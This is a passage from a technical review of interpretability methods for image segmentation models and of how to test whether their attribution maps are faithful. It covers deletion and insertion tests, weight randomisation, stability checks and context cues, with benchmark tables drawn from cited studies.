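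Automatic labels can hide this mixing. Network Dissection, a well-known labelling method, compares channels with a fixed list of concepts. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) points out that Network Dissection assigns a single concept to each channel and is not designed for channels that match several. Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021) report in *Semantic Bottlenecks* that it also leaves a large fraction of channels unidentified.

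*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) is more optimistic than earlier work. It proposes, as a working hypothesis, that much of the apparent mixing came from flawed architectures and weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret. With later architectural improvements, but the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons were.

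Two studies of language models from November 2026 are indirectly relevant to the dispute. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. If vision models behave similarly, L-CRP's practice of choosing example images by relevance is a good one, because a channel with several uses may still serve only one of them when the model segments buses. However, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that larger models need more neurons for each word or word fragment they process, so there may be too many neurons to read even if each one is readable.

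These findings can all be true, since they concern different networks, but none comes from a segmentation model. Anyone using L-CRP should therefore check that a channel's example images all show one thing before naming the channel.

### Prototypes from the training images

Another approach is to build a model that labels pixels by comparing them with examples. In Sacha, Rymarczyk and colleagues (2023), *ProtoSeg*, a standard network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. The model compares each vector z with ten learned prototypes p for every class:

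g(z, p) = log[(‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)]

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.69, and a squared distance of 9 gives 0.11, so close matches count for much more. A final layer computes class scores from the similarities. Its weights start at 1 for a class's own prototypes and −0.5 for those of other classes. During training, the procedure replaces each prototype with the features of the most similar training patch, so the user can see what it represents in a real picture, such as a bus window.

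Prototypes are useful only if they differ. Without a penalty for overlap, the areas that two prototypes of the same class marked most strongly overlapped with a mean IoU of 48% on Pascal VOC (everyday photographs) and 58% on Cityscapes (street scenes). The penalty reduced these figures to 27% and 24% and improved the segmentations. Adding more prototypes can also make results slightly worse, as happened at 16 prototypes in *Center-guided Classifier for Semantic Segmentation of Remote Sensing Images* (2025).

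Porta, Dalsasso and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Scale Grouped Prototypes for Interpretable Semantic Segmentation*, introduced ScaleProtoSeg, which learns prototypes at four scales and combines them into three groups per class. They compared both models with DeepLabv2, the ordinary network on which they build:

| Mean IoU on validation images (%) | Pascal VOC | Cityscapes | ADE20K (varied scenes) |
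|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv2 | 77.7 | 71.4 | 34.0 |
| ProtoSeg | 72.0 | 67.5 | 29.7 |
| ScaleProtoSeg | 71.8 | 69.0 | 34.2 |

ProtoSeg's loss of four to six points is substantial, although Sacha and colleagues write that their results indicate no significant decrease in performance. The comparison also favours ProtoSeg, because its best versions started from different pretrained weights than DeepLabv2. With the same kind of pretraining, it lost about 10 points on Pascal VOC and 16 on Cityscapes. ScaleProtoSeg removed the gap on ADE20K but not on the other two datasets.

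The displayed reasons are in one sense the real ones, because the model computes its class scores only from the prototype similarities. The meaning of those similarities is less clear. A feature vector can draw on a much wider area than the displayed patch, so a wheel prototype might match partly because of the road around the wheel. The display also does not show whether two patches match in shape, colour or texture.

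Porta and colleagues used annotations of object parts to test how reliably prototypes correspond to parts. Their consistency score, which measures whether a prototype marks the same part in different images, was 35 out of 100 for ProtoSeg and 39 for ScaleProtoSeg on Pascal VOC. On Cityscapes, the scores were 34 and 31. A user who sees a prototype mark a wheel in one image therefore can't assume that it will mark wheels in others. ScaleProtoSeg does have fewer active prototypes to inspect, with 23 per class on Pascal VOC compared with 158 for ProtoSeg.

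### Named concepts inside the network

A concept bottleneck makes a network represent the image as named concepts before it produces an output. Losch and colleagues inserted one into PSPNet, a network for street scenes. They trained the bottleneck's 70 channels to detect 59 parts and 11 materials, such as a car's headlight, a crosswalk or brick. The later layers computed the output from these channels.

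The loss in accuracy depended on the bottleneck's position. The unmodified network had a mean IoU of 77.6%. A bottleneck in the middle, where it replaced 1,024 channels, reduced this only slightly, to 77.4%, while an earlier one reduced it to 76.4% and one near the end to 74.7%. Developers also need images with pixel-level annotations for every concept, which are expensive to produce in fields without existing collections.

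A user can see where the bottleneck detected wheels, but not necessarily how the wheels led to the label "car". *Contextual Semantic Interpretability* (Marcos, 2020) made this objection to an earlier version, in which a highly non-linear decoder turned the concepts into the mask. A simple weighted sum would be easier to follow, but it could not represent combinations, such as a wheel meaning one thing beside a saddle and another beside a windshield.

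A more basic problem is that a channel trained to detect a concept may also encode other information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that this undermines both the explanation and any attempt to correct the model by editing a concept. If the crosswalk channel also encodes the presence of a kerb, setting that channel to zero removes the kerb information too. They propose a training penalty on information in each component that is unrelated to its concept.

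When Losch and colleagues used softmax to convert the concept values of the late bottleneck into probabilities, the mean IoU fell from 74.7% to 43.0%. The later layers may have used information in the raw values beyond which concept was present, although the conversion could also have made the network harder to train.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examines the problem in bird classifiers. A score for "curved beak" might depend on clues to the species elsewhere in the picture, and the classifier would then learn to use the score as evidence of the species. To detect this, the audit covers the relevant part of the bird and checks whether the concept score changes. The same test would suit a street-scene bottleneck. If the headlight channel stays active with the headlights covered, its name is misleading. Precise localisation cannot replace this test.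 *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) improved the segmentation of objects and concepts, but notes that accurate object segmentation is not enough to make a concept bottleneck reliable.

### Matching pixels to annotated examples

For few-shot segmenters, the explanation can point to parts of the annotated example images. AffEx, the method from *Matching-Based Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Models Are Interpretable by Design*, builds such a map from the model's own matching scores. It first applies a softmax to the scores of each pixel in the new image, which gives weights a_(q,s) that add up to one over all the example pixels. The attribution of example pixel s for target region R is then

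A_s = (1/|R|) Σ_(q in R) [a_(q,s) / Σ_(q′) a_(q′,s)]

where q′ runs over the whole new image. If an example pixel receives a total weight of 2, of which 1.5 comes from the target region, its share is 0.75. Dividing by the size of the region then rescales all the values equally. This prevents an example pixel that matches everything from dominating the map.

AffEx then makes the values negative outside the annotated object. In one example image, a bird sat beside the annotated cat. The matching scores alone gave the bird a strong positive attribution, and the sign change marked the bird as background.

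To test the maps, the paper keeps only the highest-ranked 1% or 5% of example pixels, replaces the rest with zeros, and measures how many points of mean IoU the model loses. It includes a demanding comparison, which simply uses the annotated mask with a little noise as the attribution map. These are the losses on Pascal VOC with one example image, where lower is better:

| Model | AffEx, 1% kept | Noisy mask, 1% kept | AffEx, 5% kept | Noisy mask, 5% kept |
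|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCAMA | 20.2 | 33.6 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| DMTNet | 16.3 | 31.0 | 7.8 | 23.7 |
| INSID3 | 33.0 | 45.3 | 4.4 | 25.2 |
| SANSA | 37.9 | 56.6 | 10.0 | 28.1 |
| GF-SAM | 34.7 | 11.4 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Matcher | 41.6 | 28.4 | 15.8 | 6.1 |

For the first four models, AffEx found much more useful pixels than the noisy mask. It also beat all the other attribution methods in this setting, several of which did worse than the noisy mask. Most of the advantage came from the matching scores, not the sign change. Without the sign change, DCAMA's loss at 1% was 22.9, still far below 33.6.

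For GF-SAM and Matcher, the noisy mask did clearly better. These models use the matches only to place point prompts for the Segment Anything Model, which then outlines the object. A test in the paper confirmed that matching matters less in them. When the strongest half of the similarities inside the annotated object was lowered, GF-SAM lost 31% of its mean IoU and Matcher 24%, while DCAMA lost 58% and INSID3 83%. The matching scores are therefore a good explanation only when matching largely determines the mask. In GF-SAM and Matcher, they can explain why the prompts were placed where they were, but explaining the outline requires another method for the decoder.

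## Is the map true to the model?

The test of AffEx kept only the highest-ranked pixels and measured how much worse the segmentation got. Similar tests work for any attribution map. Since there is no correct map to compare with, they check whether the map behaves as a faithful one would. Removing the pixels it ranks highest should lower the region score. The map should also change if the network's weights are scrambled, and it should usually stay the same after a tiny change to the image.

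### Removing and restoring pixels

A deletion test removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and records the region score after each step. An insertion test starts with an image that consists only of the fill value and restores the pixels in the same order. Researchers usually summarise each curve by the area under it. With K equal steps, the area is approximately

AUC = (1/K) Σ_k [S(x_(k−1)) + S(x_k)] / 2

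where x_k is the image after step k. A faithful map should have a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

Suppose we grey out an image a quarter of its pixels at a time and record the model's sidewalk score at each step. In the map's order, the scores are 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and the area under the curve is 0.39. In a random order, the scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the area is 0.59. The difference of 0.20 is more useful than the 0.39 alone, which means little because a fragile model would have a small area whatever the order.

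In segmentation, the user should fix the target region before removing any part of the image. If the software recomputed the region at every step, the mask could shrink to a few confident pixels, keeping the mean probability high while the object vanished. Because removing the object lowers the score for almost any model, a copy of the predicted mask would also do well as an attribution map. An attribution method should therefore have to beat both that copy and a random removal order.

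The two tests can disagree about the same faithful map. For the model that recognises a sidewalk by either its kerb or the parked cars, a map could rank the kerb first and the cars last. This map does almost perfectly on insertion, because the kerb alone restores the score to 0.9, but badly on deletion, because the score stays at 0.9 until the cars are removed. *READ* (2026), a paper on explaining video models, subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single number, which would hide this disagreement, but it also reports the two curves separately.

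A good insertion score also doesn't guarantee that the model reaches its answer from the retained pixels in the same way as from the full image. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimised maps directly for insertion and found that the score could stay high even when the internal features behind the original prediction had partly changed.

### Scrambling the weights

Randomisation checks test whether a map depends on what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues illustrate this with the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the map. For a real network, they randomised the weights all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in one layer at a time. A related check trains a second network on shuffled labels. That network has nothing meaningful to learn, so its maps should not highlight the parts of the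 image that matter for the real task.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* treats the check as a necessary condition, so a method can pass and still be wrong. Even a failure can be hard to interpret, because the outcome depends on the images. Plain gradient maps changed in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments. In *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), they hardly changed, and neither did the maps from two more elaborate methods, while Grad-CAM maps changed a lot. Training on shuffled labels produced a similar pattern.

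*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested this dependence on images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit, another learned to name the shape, and a third kept random weights. The maps of the trained networks highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of the random network. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed this test. With only one object, a map that follows any visible structure would highlight that object for every network, so the original test could not have distinguished the networks as clearly.

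Segmentation complicates the weight-scrambling test in two ways when only a one-by-one convolution follows the chosen layer. First, the elementwise form of Grad-CAM is zero outside the target region whatever the weights are. A comparison over the whole image could then show high similarity even if every value inside the region had changed, so the user should also compare the values inside. Second, the averaged form of Grad-CAM produces a rescaled copy of the logits. Scrambling the weights changes the logits and therefore the map, so the method passes the test even though it can't show any use of context.

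### Small changes to the image

A stability test changes the image in a way that leaves the prediction the same, then compares the maps. Hassan, Sardar and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *From Principles to Practice* on models that map crops and flood risk from satellite images. They shifted the acquisition dates by up to seven days or the measured brightness by up to 5%, and computed the rank correlation between the attributions before and after. The correlation was 0.52 to 0.57 for their ordinary models and 0.82 to 0.88 for those trained with additional constraints.

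Rank correlation is a reasonable choice because it compares the importance of the same input before and after. A comparison of averages does not. Mastroianni and Sager-Müller (2024), in *Validation of ML Models from the Field of XAI for Computer Vision*, varied the brightness of street scenes and measured the change in each map's average attribution:

| | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
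| Change in average, cars | 0.005 | 0.043 | 0.194 |
| Change in average, people | 0.005 | 0.022 | 0.389 |
| Overlap with the correct mask, cars | 0.001 | 0.472 | 0.929 |
| Overlap with the correct mask, people | 0.003 | 0.287 | 0.640 |

If a map's only bright pixel moved to the opposite corner of the image, the map's average would not change, so it would count as perfectly stable. The plain gradient maps were also the most concentrated, with a few high values and many low ones. Their averages were probably small to begin with, so they could not change much.

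Mastroianni and Sager-Müller rejected the plain gradient in favour of Grad-CAM because the gradient's overlap was low and its heatmap was unreadable. A map that highlights every pixel gets the maximum score on their overlap measure, so broad maps tend to score higher than scattered dots. They did not test whether the highlighted pixels affected the model. The gradient maps may well have been poor, but this evidence only shows that they were implausible.

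A map can also be stable without being faithful, for example if it highlights the same blob in the centre of every image. A faithful map should change if the model switches from one cue to another, even when the output stays the same, so a low stability score is a reason to look closer but not always a defect.

### Four methods on the same photographs

Sakib and colleagues' benchmark from March 2026 applies several of these tests to segmentation. It uses two collections of everyday photographs, Pascal VOC and SBD (the Semantic Boundaries Dataset), and three pretrained networks: DeepLabV3, FCN and LRASPP. SBD's photographs come from Pascal VOC, so the two collections are not independent.

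The benchmark removes the top 20% of pixels and treats those inside the target region separately from those outside. If S is the original region score, S_in the score without the inside pixels, and S_out the score without the outside pixels, then

target deletion drop = (S − S_in) / S

off-target drop = |S − S_out| / S

leakage = off-target drop / target deletion drop

Suppose the score is 0.90. It falls to 0.45 without the target pixels and to 0.81 without the outside pixels. The target deletion drop is 0.45/0.90 = 0.5, the off-target drop is 0.09/0.90 = 0.1, and the leakage is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. On the benchmark, a larger target deletion drop and less leakage are better.

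Sakib and colleagues compared two methods that use only gradients (GPA and EGA), one that changes regions of the image and measures the effect (RIA), and their own method, Dual-Evidence Attribution (DEA), which combines the two approaches. DEA gives extra weight to places where the gradients and the region changes agree. Where the gradients are unstable, it keeps the evidence from the region changes.

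DEA had a larger target deletion drop than the gradient-only methods in all completed runs, though it took more computation. Some advantage was to be expected, because DEA builds its maps partly by changing the image and measuring the score, much as the deletion test does. Among the four methods in the benchmark, those that did better on deletion tended to have less stable maps, so choosing a method by stability alone could lead to a less faithful one.

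Insertion gave a different ranking. These are the average gains in the region score, with the standard deviation across runs:

| | GPA | EGA | RIA | DEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBD (11 runs) | 0.281 ± 0.196 | 0.226 ± 0.199 | 0.097 ± 0.037 | 0.114 ± 0.047 |
| Pascal VOC (6 runs) | 0.123 ± 0.094 | 0.060 ± 0.009 | 0.031 ± 0.013 | 0.074 ± 0.017 |

On SBD, both gradient methods beat DEA at insertion, reversing their order under deletion. On Pascal VOC, GPA still came first but DEA overtook EGA. Sakib and colleagues explain that broader maps do better at insertion even when they are less selective. This is plausible because pixels spread over a wide area can restore a rough impression of the whole scene. Results varied widely between runs, though, so the order of GPA and EGA on SBD is uncertain.

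One network can also dominate an average. EGA's mean off-target drop on Pascal VOC was 0.982, but it was about 2.565 for DeepLabV3, 0.265 for FCN and 0.116 for LRASPP. A score can't fall by more than 100%, so removing the outside pixels must have raised DeepLabV3's score sharply in some images. This probably happened where the model had mostly missed the annotated object and the score started low. A rise from 0.02 to 0.12, for example, is a relative change of 5.

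### When leakage is correct

The leakage score is based on the assumption that the evidence for an object should lie inside it. If a model uses context, a faithful map will also highlight areas outside the object, and the score will penalise it for doing so.

Suppose a model needs the bicycle to label a rider. Removing the rider's own pixels lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.45, and removing the bicycle lowers it to 0.54. A faithful map ranks the bicycle first among the pixels outside the rider, which gives an off-target drop of 0.4 and a leakage of 0.8. An unfaithful map that ranks a blank wall first gets a leakage of 0, because removing the wall doesn't change the score. The benchmark would therefore rate the unfaithful map higher. It would also have given Hoyer and colleagues' map of the cow photograph a worse rating for highlighting the road, even though the road had caused the model's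 mistake.

A similar doubt applies to one of the failures that Sakib and colleagues list for DEA, in which textured areas that often appear with the object receive attribution because changing them repeatedly affects the score. If changing an area really affects the score, highlighting it may be right. But the effect could also come from the fill, so the user would have to repeat the test with a different fill.

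The off-target drop is still worth measuring. Comparing it with the drop from removing an equal number of random pixels outside the object shows whether the map has found context that the model uses. But we can't say that a low value is better without knowing how much the model depends on context.

### Were the highlighted areas equal?

Hammoud, Gizzini and Ghandour (2026), in *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI in Semantic Segmentation*, tested six methods related to Grad-CAM on a model that finds buildings in aerial images. They counted every pixel with a heat value above 0.4 as highlighted, without equalizing the highlighted area across maps. They then ran the model once with the highlighted pixels removed and once with only those pixels left. The figures below come from their tables, which their text sometimes contradicts. For example, Score-CAM's precision in the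 second test is 0.94 in the text but 0.29 in the table.

| Method | Buildings found, highlights removed | Buildings found, only highlights left | Background labelled building, only highlights left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 93.6% | 93.6% | 1.4% |
| Score-CAM | 49.1% | 74.8% | 45.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 75.1% | 49.0% | 59.2% |
| XGrad-CAM | 85.6% | 52.9% | 70.8% |
| Ablation-CAM | 85.6% | 51.1% | 67.8% |
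| Grad-CAM | 85.7% | 54.8% | 72.9% |
| Eigen-CAM | 89.0% | 47.5% | 40.3% |

Score-CAM weights channels by the model's scores instead of by gradients. When the pixels it highlighted were removed, the share of building pixels that the model found fell by 44.5 percentage points, compared with only 7.9 points for Grad-CAM. Hammoud and colleagues conclude that Score-CAM is the most effective method.

However, Hammoud and colleagues don't report how much of the image each method highlighted. A method that highlights more removes more evidence in the first test and keeps more in the second, so a large area alone could explain why Score-CAM won both. The area depends on the cut-off, which they set at 0.4 after comparing results for 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Two maps can rank the pixels identically and still highlight different amounts of the image. For example, squaring every value in a map that runs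 from 0 to 1 keeps the pixels in the same order, but a cut-off of 0.4 then selects only those whose original value was above 0.63. Removing the same percentage of pixels for each method would avoid this problem.

The test that keeps only the highlighted areas has a more serious problem. With Grad-CAM, the model labelled 73% of the background as building but only 55% of the actual buildings. Background pixels were also more likely than building pixels to be labelled as building with Grad-CAM++, XGrad-CAM and Ablation-CAM. The model was evidently reacting to the blanked-out areas, perhaps because they resembled flat roofs, so the number of building pixels it found is weak evidence about the maps.

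In another version, Hammoud and colleagues kept all the building pixels as well as the highlighted ones. With Grad-CAM's highlights, the model found 58% of the building pixels and labelled 52% of the background as building. They take such results as proof that surrounding pixels affect the model's predictions. But the blank fill could have caused the same errors. They did not test the model on the building pixels alone, which would have shown what the highlights added.

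It is also unclear how general the figures are. The counts add up to about 262,000 pixels, the number in one 512-by-512 image, so they describe either a single image or an average over several. Hammoud and colleagues give no measure of variation between images.

### The fill and the cut-off can change the winner

The fill value matters to the evaluation as much as to the maps themselves. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared seven attribution methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They also included a random order. These are some of the areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better:

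| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Attention masking stops the transformer from using a patch, so no fill is necessary. With masking, all three methods clearly beat the random order. With black patches, none of them clearly did, and HiResCAM was slightly worse than random. The black value was far outside the range of the scans, and the model's confidence collapsed regardless of where the patches were placed. Without the random order for comparison, the values of about 0.35 in the black column would look excellent because they are low.

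Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout also changed order between columns, but the differences were smaller than the measurement uncertainty. Poolpol and colleagues found that the two methods tied under attention masking over the whole curve, but that Gradient Attention Rollout led (0.110 to 0.117) over the first 30% of removals. The classifier was only 57% accurate on three classes, so the ranking may not carry over to other models.

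The experiment also shows why all maps in a comparison should explain the same output. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all classes, its area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random. A similar loss could occur in segmentation if one method explained a single car and another explained every car in the street.

More realistic fills may help. In *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, Zhu et al. (2026) used a diffusion model to reconstruct the removed regions and reached significantly different judgments of attribution methods, which they consider more reliable. However, a reconstruction can restore the removed evidence, as LILI's did. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) warns that deletion can also reward the shape of the removed region instead of its content. In segmentation, cutting out exactly a car's pixels leaves a car-shaped hole, and the model may still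 recognise the outline.

### Overlap measures something else

Many studies score a map by how well it overlaps with the correct mask. This measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, found that better localization does not always mean greater faithfulness to the model. They trained a brain tumour classifier in the usual way and then with an extra penalty for Grad-CAM maps that were inconsistent when the image was flipped or cropped. They used 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients.

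| | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value lies in the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of attribution in the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Removing whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both overlap measures improved, but deletion became slightly worse, insertion became slightly better, and the third test stayed level. The differences in deletion and insertion are small compared with their variation between groups of patients. The result is therefore weak evidence that faithfulness fell, and it does not support the idea that faithfulness rose with overlap.

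The low overlap may even have reflected the model accurately. For pituitary tumours, only 7% of the ordinary model's maps had their highest value inside the tumour, although the model classified 95% of these tumours correctly. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that information outside the tumour can predict its type in this dataset, for example through the choice of slice. If the model used such information, a faithful map would have to highlight areas outside the tumour.

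In Hassan and colleagues' crop experiment, the measures did improve together. The overlap between the Grad-CAM++ maps and the field boundaries rose from 0.38 to 0.67, the deletion area fell from 0.61 to 0.27, and the insertion area rose from 0.49 to 0.78. As in the tumour study, this compares two trained models, not two maps of the same model. The second model could have lost confidence faster under any order of deletion, though that would not explain the better insertion result. Testing each model with a random order as well would have made the comparison more convincing.

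Overlap is also a flawed measure of location. Somani (2025), in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, points out that explanations often mark only parts of an object, while the mask covers all of it. If a model recognises a bus by its wheels, a perfect map of the wheels has a low IoU with the bus. Scores based on the highest pixel can instead be too high. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* breaks ties for the highest value at random, because a uniform map would get a perfect score if every tie counted as a hit.

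### A minimum protocol

No single test is enough, but a fairly small set would have caught most of the problems above:

1. Choose the target region and the region score from the unaltered image, and use them for every attribution method and every test.
2. Run deletion and insertion at several fixed fractions, such as 5, 10, 20, 40 and 60% of the pixels. Use the same fractions for every method, and report both curves.
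3. Repeat the tests with at least two kinds of fill, such as a blur and realistic inpainting. If the ranking changes, report that no method clearly won.
4. Include a random order, a blob in the centre of the image and the predicted mask as controls. An attribution method that can't beat them has not shown that its ranking adds anything.
5. Remove equal numbers of top-ranked and random pixels outside the object. Report the difference as evidence about context, without treating it as an error.
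6. Scramble the weights while keeping the target region fixed, and compare the maps both across the image and inside the region. Also check that the map changes when the user asks about a different class.
7. Make small changes that leave the prediction intact, and compare the rankings of corresponding pixels. Read the result together with the deletion and insertion scores.
8. Report overlap with the correct mask separately, as a measure of plausibility.
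9. Give the variation between images and the results for each network, so that one unusual case can't decide the average.

The deletion and insertion tests take 80 model runs per image with five fractions, two fills, one attribution map and three controls, which is far fewer than a single RISE map needs.

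## What makes evidence relevant to the task?

Deciding whether a model should have used parked cars to label a sidewalk takes more than checking whether they lie inside the mask. Being inside the mask and being relevant are separate properties, as these examples show:

| | Relevant | Incidental |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the mask | The shape of the object | A caliper mark lying on an organ |
| Outside the mask | A kerb beside a sidewalk | Cars parked beside a sidewalk |

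Caliper marks are the small crosses that an operator places on an ultrasound image to measure a structure. A model can learn to use the crosses to find the organ, but they are not part of the anatomy and many scans have none.

What counts as inside a mask also depends on labelling conventions. In Cordts, Omran and colleagues (2016), *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, the sidewalk label includes the kerb. Mapillary Vistas, another street-scene dataset, has a separate "Curb" class, according to the class list published by the open-source project OpenMMLab. The kerb is therefore inside the sidewalk mask in only one of the datasets, though it is equally useful for finding the sidewalk in both. Under the labelling policy in Cityscapes' *Dataset Overview*, annotators also give an object's label to anything visible through it, so sky between leaves counts as tree. A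 model that found trees by those patches of sky could have a context share near zero.

Researchers disagree about what makes a cue illegitimate. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers and counted the standards they used. A paper could use several. The most common standard, in 44% of papers, was whether the cue holds on new data, followed by relevance to the task (36%), harm (28%), whether a person would use the cue (18%), and causation (4%). Papers that appealed to relevance often assumed that the background was irrelevant without defining relevance.

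### Agreement with the annotation rules

Written labelling rules, where they exist, are the natural starting point for deciding what evidence is relevant. Cityscapes defines a sidewalk as a surface for pedestrians or cyclists that is separated from the road by an obstacle, such as a kerb or poles, and not just by painted markings. Kerbs and poles are therefore permitted evidence, but recognising sidewalks only by a painted line would contradict the definition.

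The rules can also show that a permitted cue is not enough. A rider is someone relying on a device to move, but a person pushing a bicycle, or standing with both legs on the same side of it, is a pedestrian. A model that labels everyone near a bicycle as a rider uses relevant evidence badly.

The judgement that parked cars are incidental holds for an ordinary street, but not for every scene. A pedestrian zone counts as "sidewalk" if cars may not drive there during business hours, but as "ground" if cars and pedestrians share it all day. A photograph may not show which rule applies, in which case a parked car could be reasonable evidence against "sidewalk".

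Many datasets have poorer instructions than this. *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (Rädsch, 2022) found a gap between the instructions annotators need and those they get. The study also compared the work of 156 professional annotators and 708 crowdworkers on 14,040 images. Adding example images to the instructions significantly improved the annotations, while longer text alone did not. Anyone using labeling instructions to judge a model should therefore look at the example images too, since they may convey distinctions that the text leaves out.

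### Agreement with expert knowledge

Experts can fill gaps in the rules by marking where the relevant evidence is. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) trained chest X-ray classifiers to concentrate their heatmaps inside boxes that radiologists had drawn around signs of disease. The boxes were coarse and could contain a lot of normal tissue and miss part of the disease, so attribution inside a box was not necessarily on the disease. Faruqui and Dubey did not require the heatmaps to fill the boxes, because that would have rewarded diffuse attention.

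An expert may also find an incidental cue meaningful. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of skin markers drawn by dermatologists, which have a medical meaning but no causal effect on the diagnosis. A model might also use a real sign of disease that experts have overlooked. Bell and Wang point out that developers often want systems that outperform people, so it is odd to require that they resemble human judgement. An expert's objection is a good reason to investigate a cue, but it doesn't prove that the cue is a shortcut.

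The expert must judge the evidence as well as the answer. Rizzo and colleagues note that a model could tell zebras from salmon by their stripes and gills or by the savannas and rivers around them. A zoologist would agree with the labels whichever evidence the model used.

### Stability across places and instruments

Stability is easier to measure. Suppose parked cars line 90% of the sidewalks in one city and 30% in another, while kerbs border 95% in the first and 92% in the second. A model that relies on kerbs should transfer better between the two cities than one that relies on parked cars.

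However, no cue is stable everywhere, and Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely specify where a cue has to be stable. A cue may remain stable in another city but not on another continent. Researchers can test whether a cue is stable enough only after someone lists the cities, hospitals or scanners where the model will run.

A stable cue can also be incidental. In one of Bell and Wang's examples, the tidal range predicts how bright the night is because both depend on the phase of the moon, but changing the tide would not change the light. Something similar can happen in medical datasets. According to *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024), several common benchmarks contain images cropped around the object, so a model that favours the centre could do well on all of them but fail on uncropped scans.

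### Causal connection to the label

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, propose testing whether an image causes its annotation by asking whether editing the image before it was annotated could have changed the annotation. Such an edit could have changed a hand-drawn mask but not a laboratory result.

We can ask the same question about parts of an image. If we erased the parked cars, a careful annotator would still label the visible paving as sidewalk. If we replaced the kerb with a painted line, the Cityscapes rules would no longer support that label. So the kerb, unlike the cars, is causally connected to the label.

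*CausalCLIPSeg* (2025), a method for segmenting medical images from text descriptions, makes the stricter assumption that background pixels have no causal link to the mask and are correlated with it only through imaging conditions, such as the scanner or protocol. That assumption is too strict for classes defined by their surroundings, such as riders, because erasing the bicycle could change the label to "person".

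The test can fail because annotators can take shortcuts too. If they used the caliper marks to decide where an organ ended, erasing the marks would have changed their masks, so the marks would count as a cause of the masks. Castro and colleagues warn that a model trained on manual masks learns to reproduce the annotation process rather than the true anatomy. A better test is whether the edit would change the mask drawn by someone who follows the written rules and ignores the marks.

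Bell and Wang say causal definitions are rare partly because it is difficult to infer causes from a fixed dataset. Segmentation researchers can reduce this difficulty by editing a few images and asking people to label them again. This version of the causal test seems the best basis for deciding whether a cue is relevant. Stability then helps to predict how much damage an incidental cue could do and whether a relevant cue will be available.

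### The case for context and the case against

The best argument for allowing context is that some objects are ambiguous without it. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) show a car that a classifier labeled a plug with 46% confidence from a tight crop, but a car with 80% confidence from the whole image. They also cite an experiment in which a classifier trained only on backgrounds correctly identified nearly 75% of the images that an object-only classifier got wrong. They therefore object to dismissing every frequent combination of object and background as spurious.

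Most of this evidence comes from classification, but Janouskova and colleagues also describe Cutie, a video segmentation model. Cutie worked better when it divided its attention between the object and the background than when it attended only to the object.

The same paper also shows the risk. The classifier recognised an apple with 99% confidence from a crop, but labelled it a tennis ball with 89% confidence when the image included the surroundings.

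Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026), in *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, make a stronger case for restricting context in segmentation. They trained U-Nets to segment landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and cats and dogs in real indoor or outdoor photographs. In one version of the training data, class and scene were unrelated. In the other, they matched in 95% of images. The test images contained every combination equally often. These are the percentages of the animals' pixels that the models got wrong after standard training:

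| Images and encoder | Wrong animal, unrelated | Wrong animal, 95% matched | Labelled background, unrelated | Labelled background, 95% matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, convolutional | 5.7 | 12.6 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Birds, transformer | 6.1 | 10.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Cats and dogs, convolutional | 8.4 | 11.6 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
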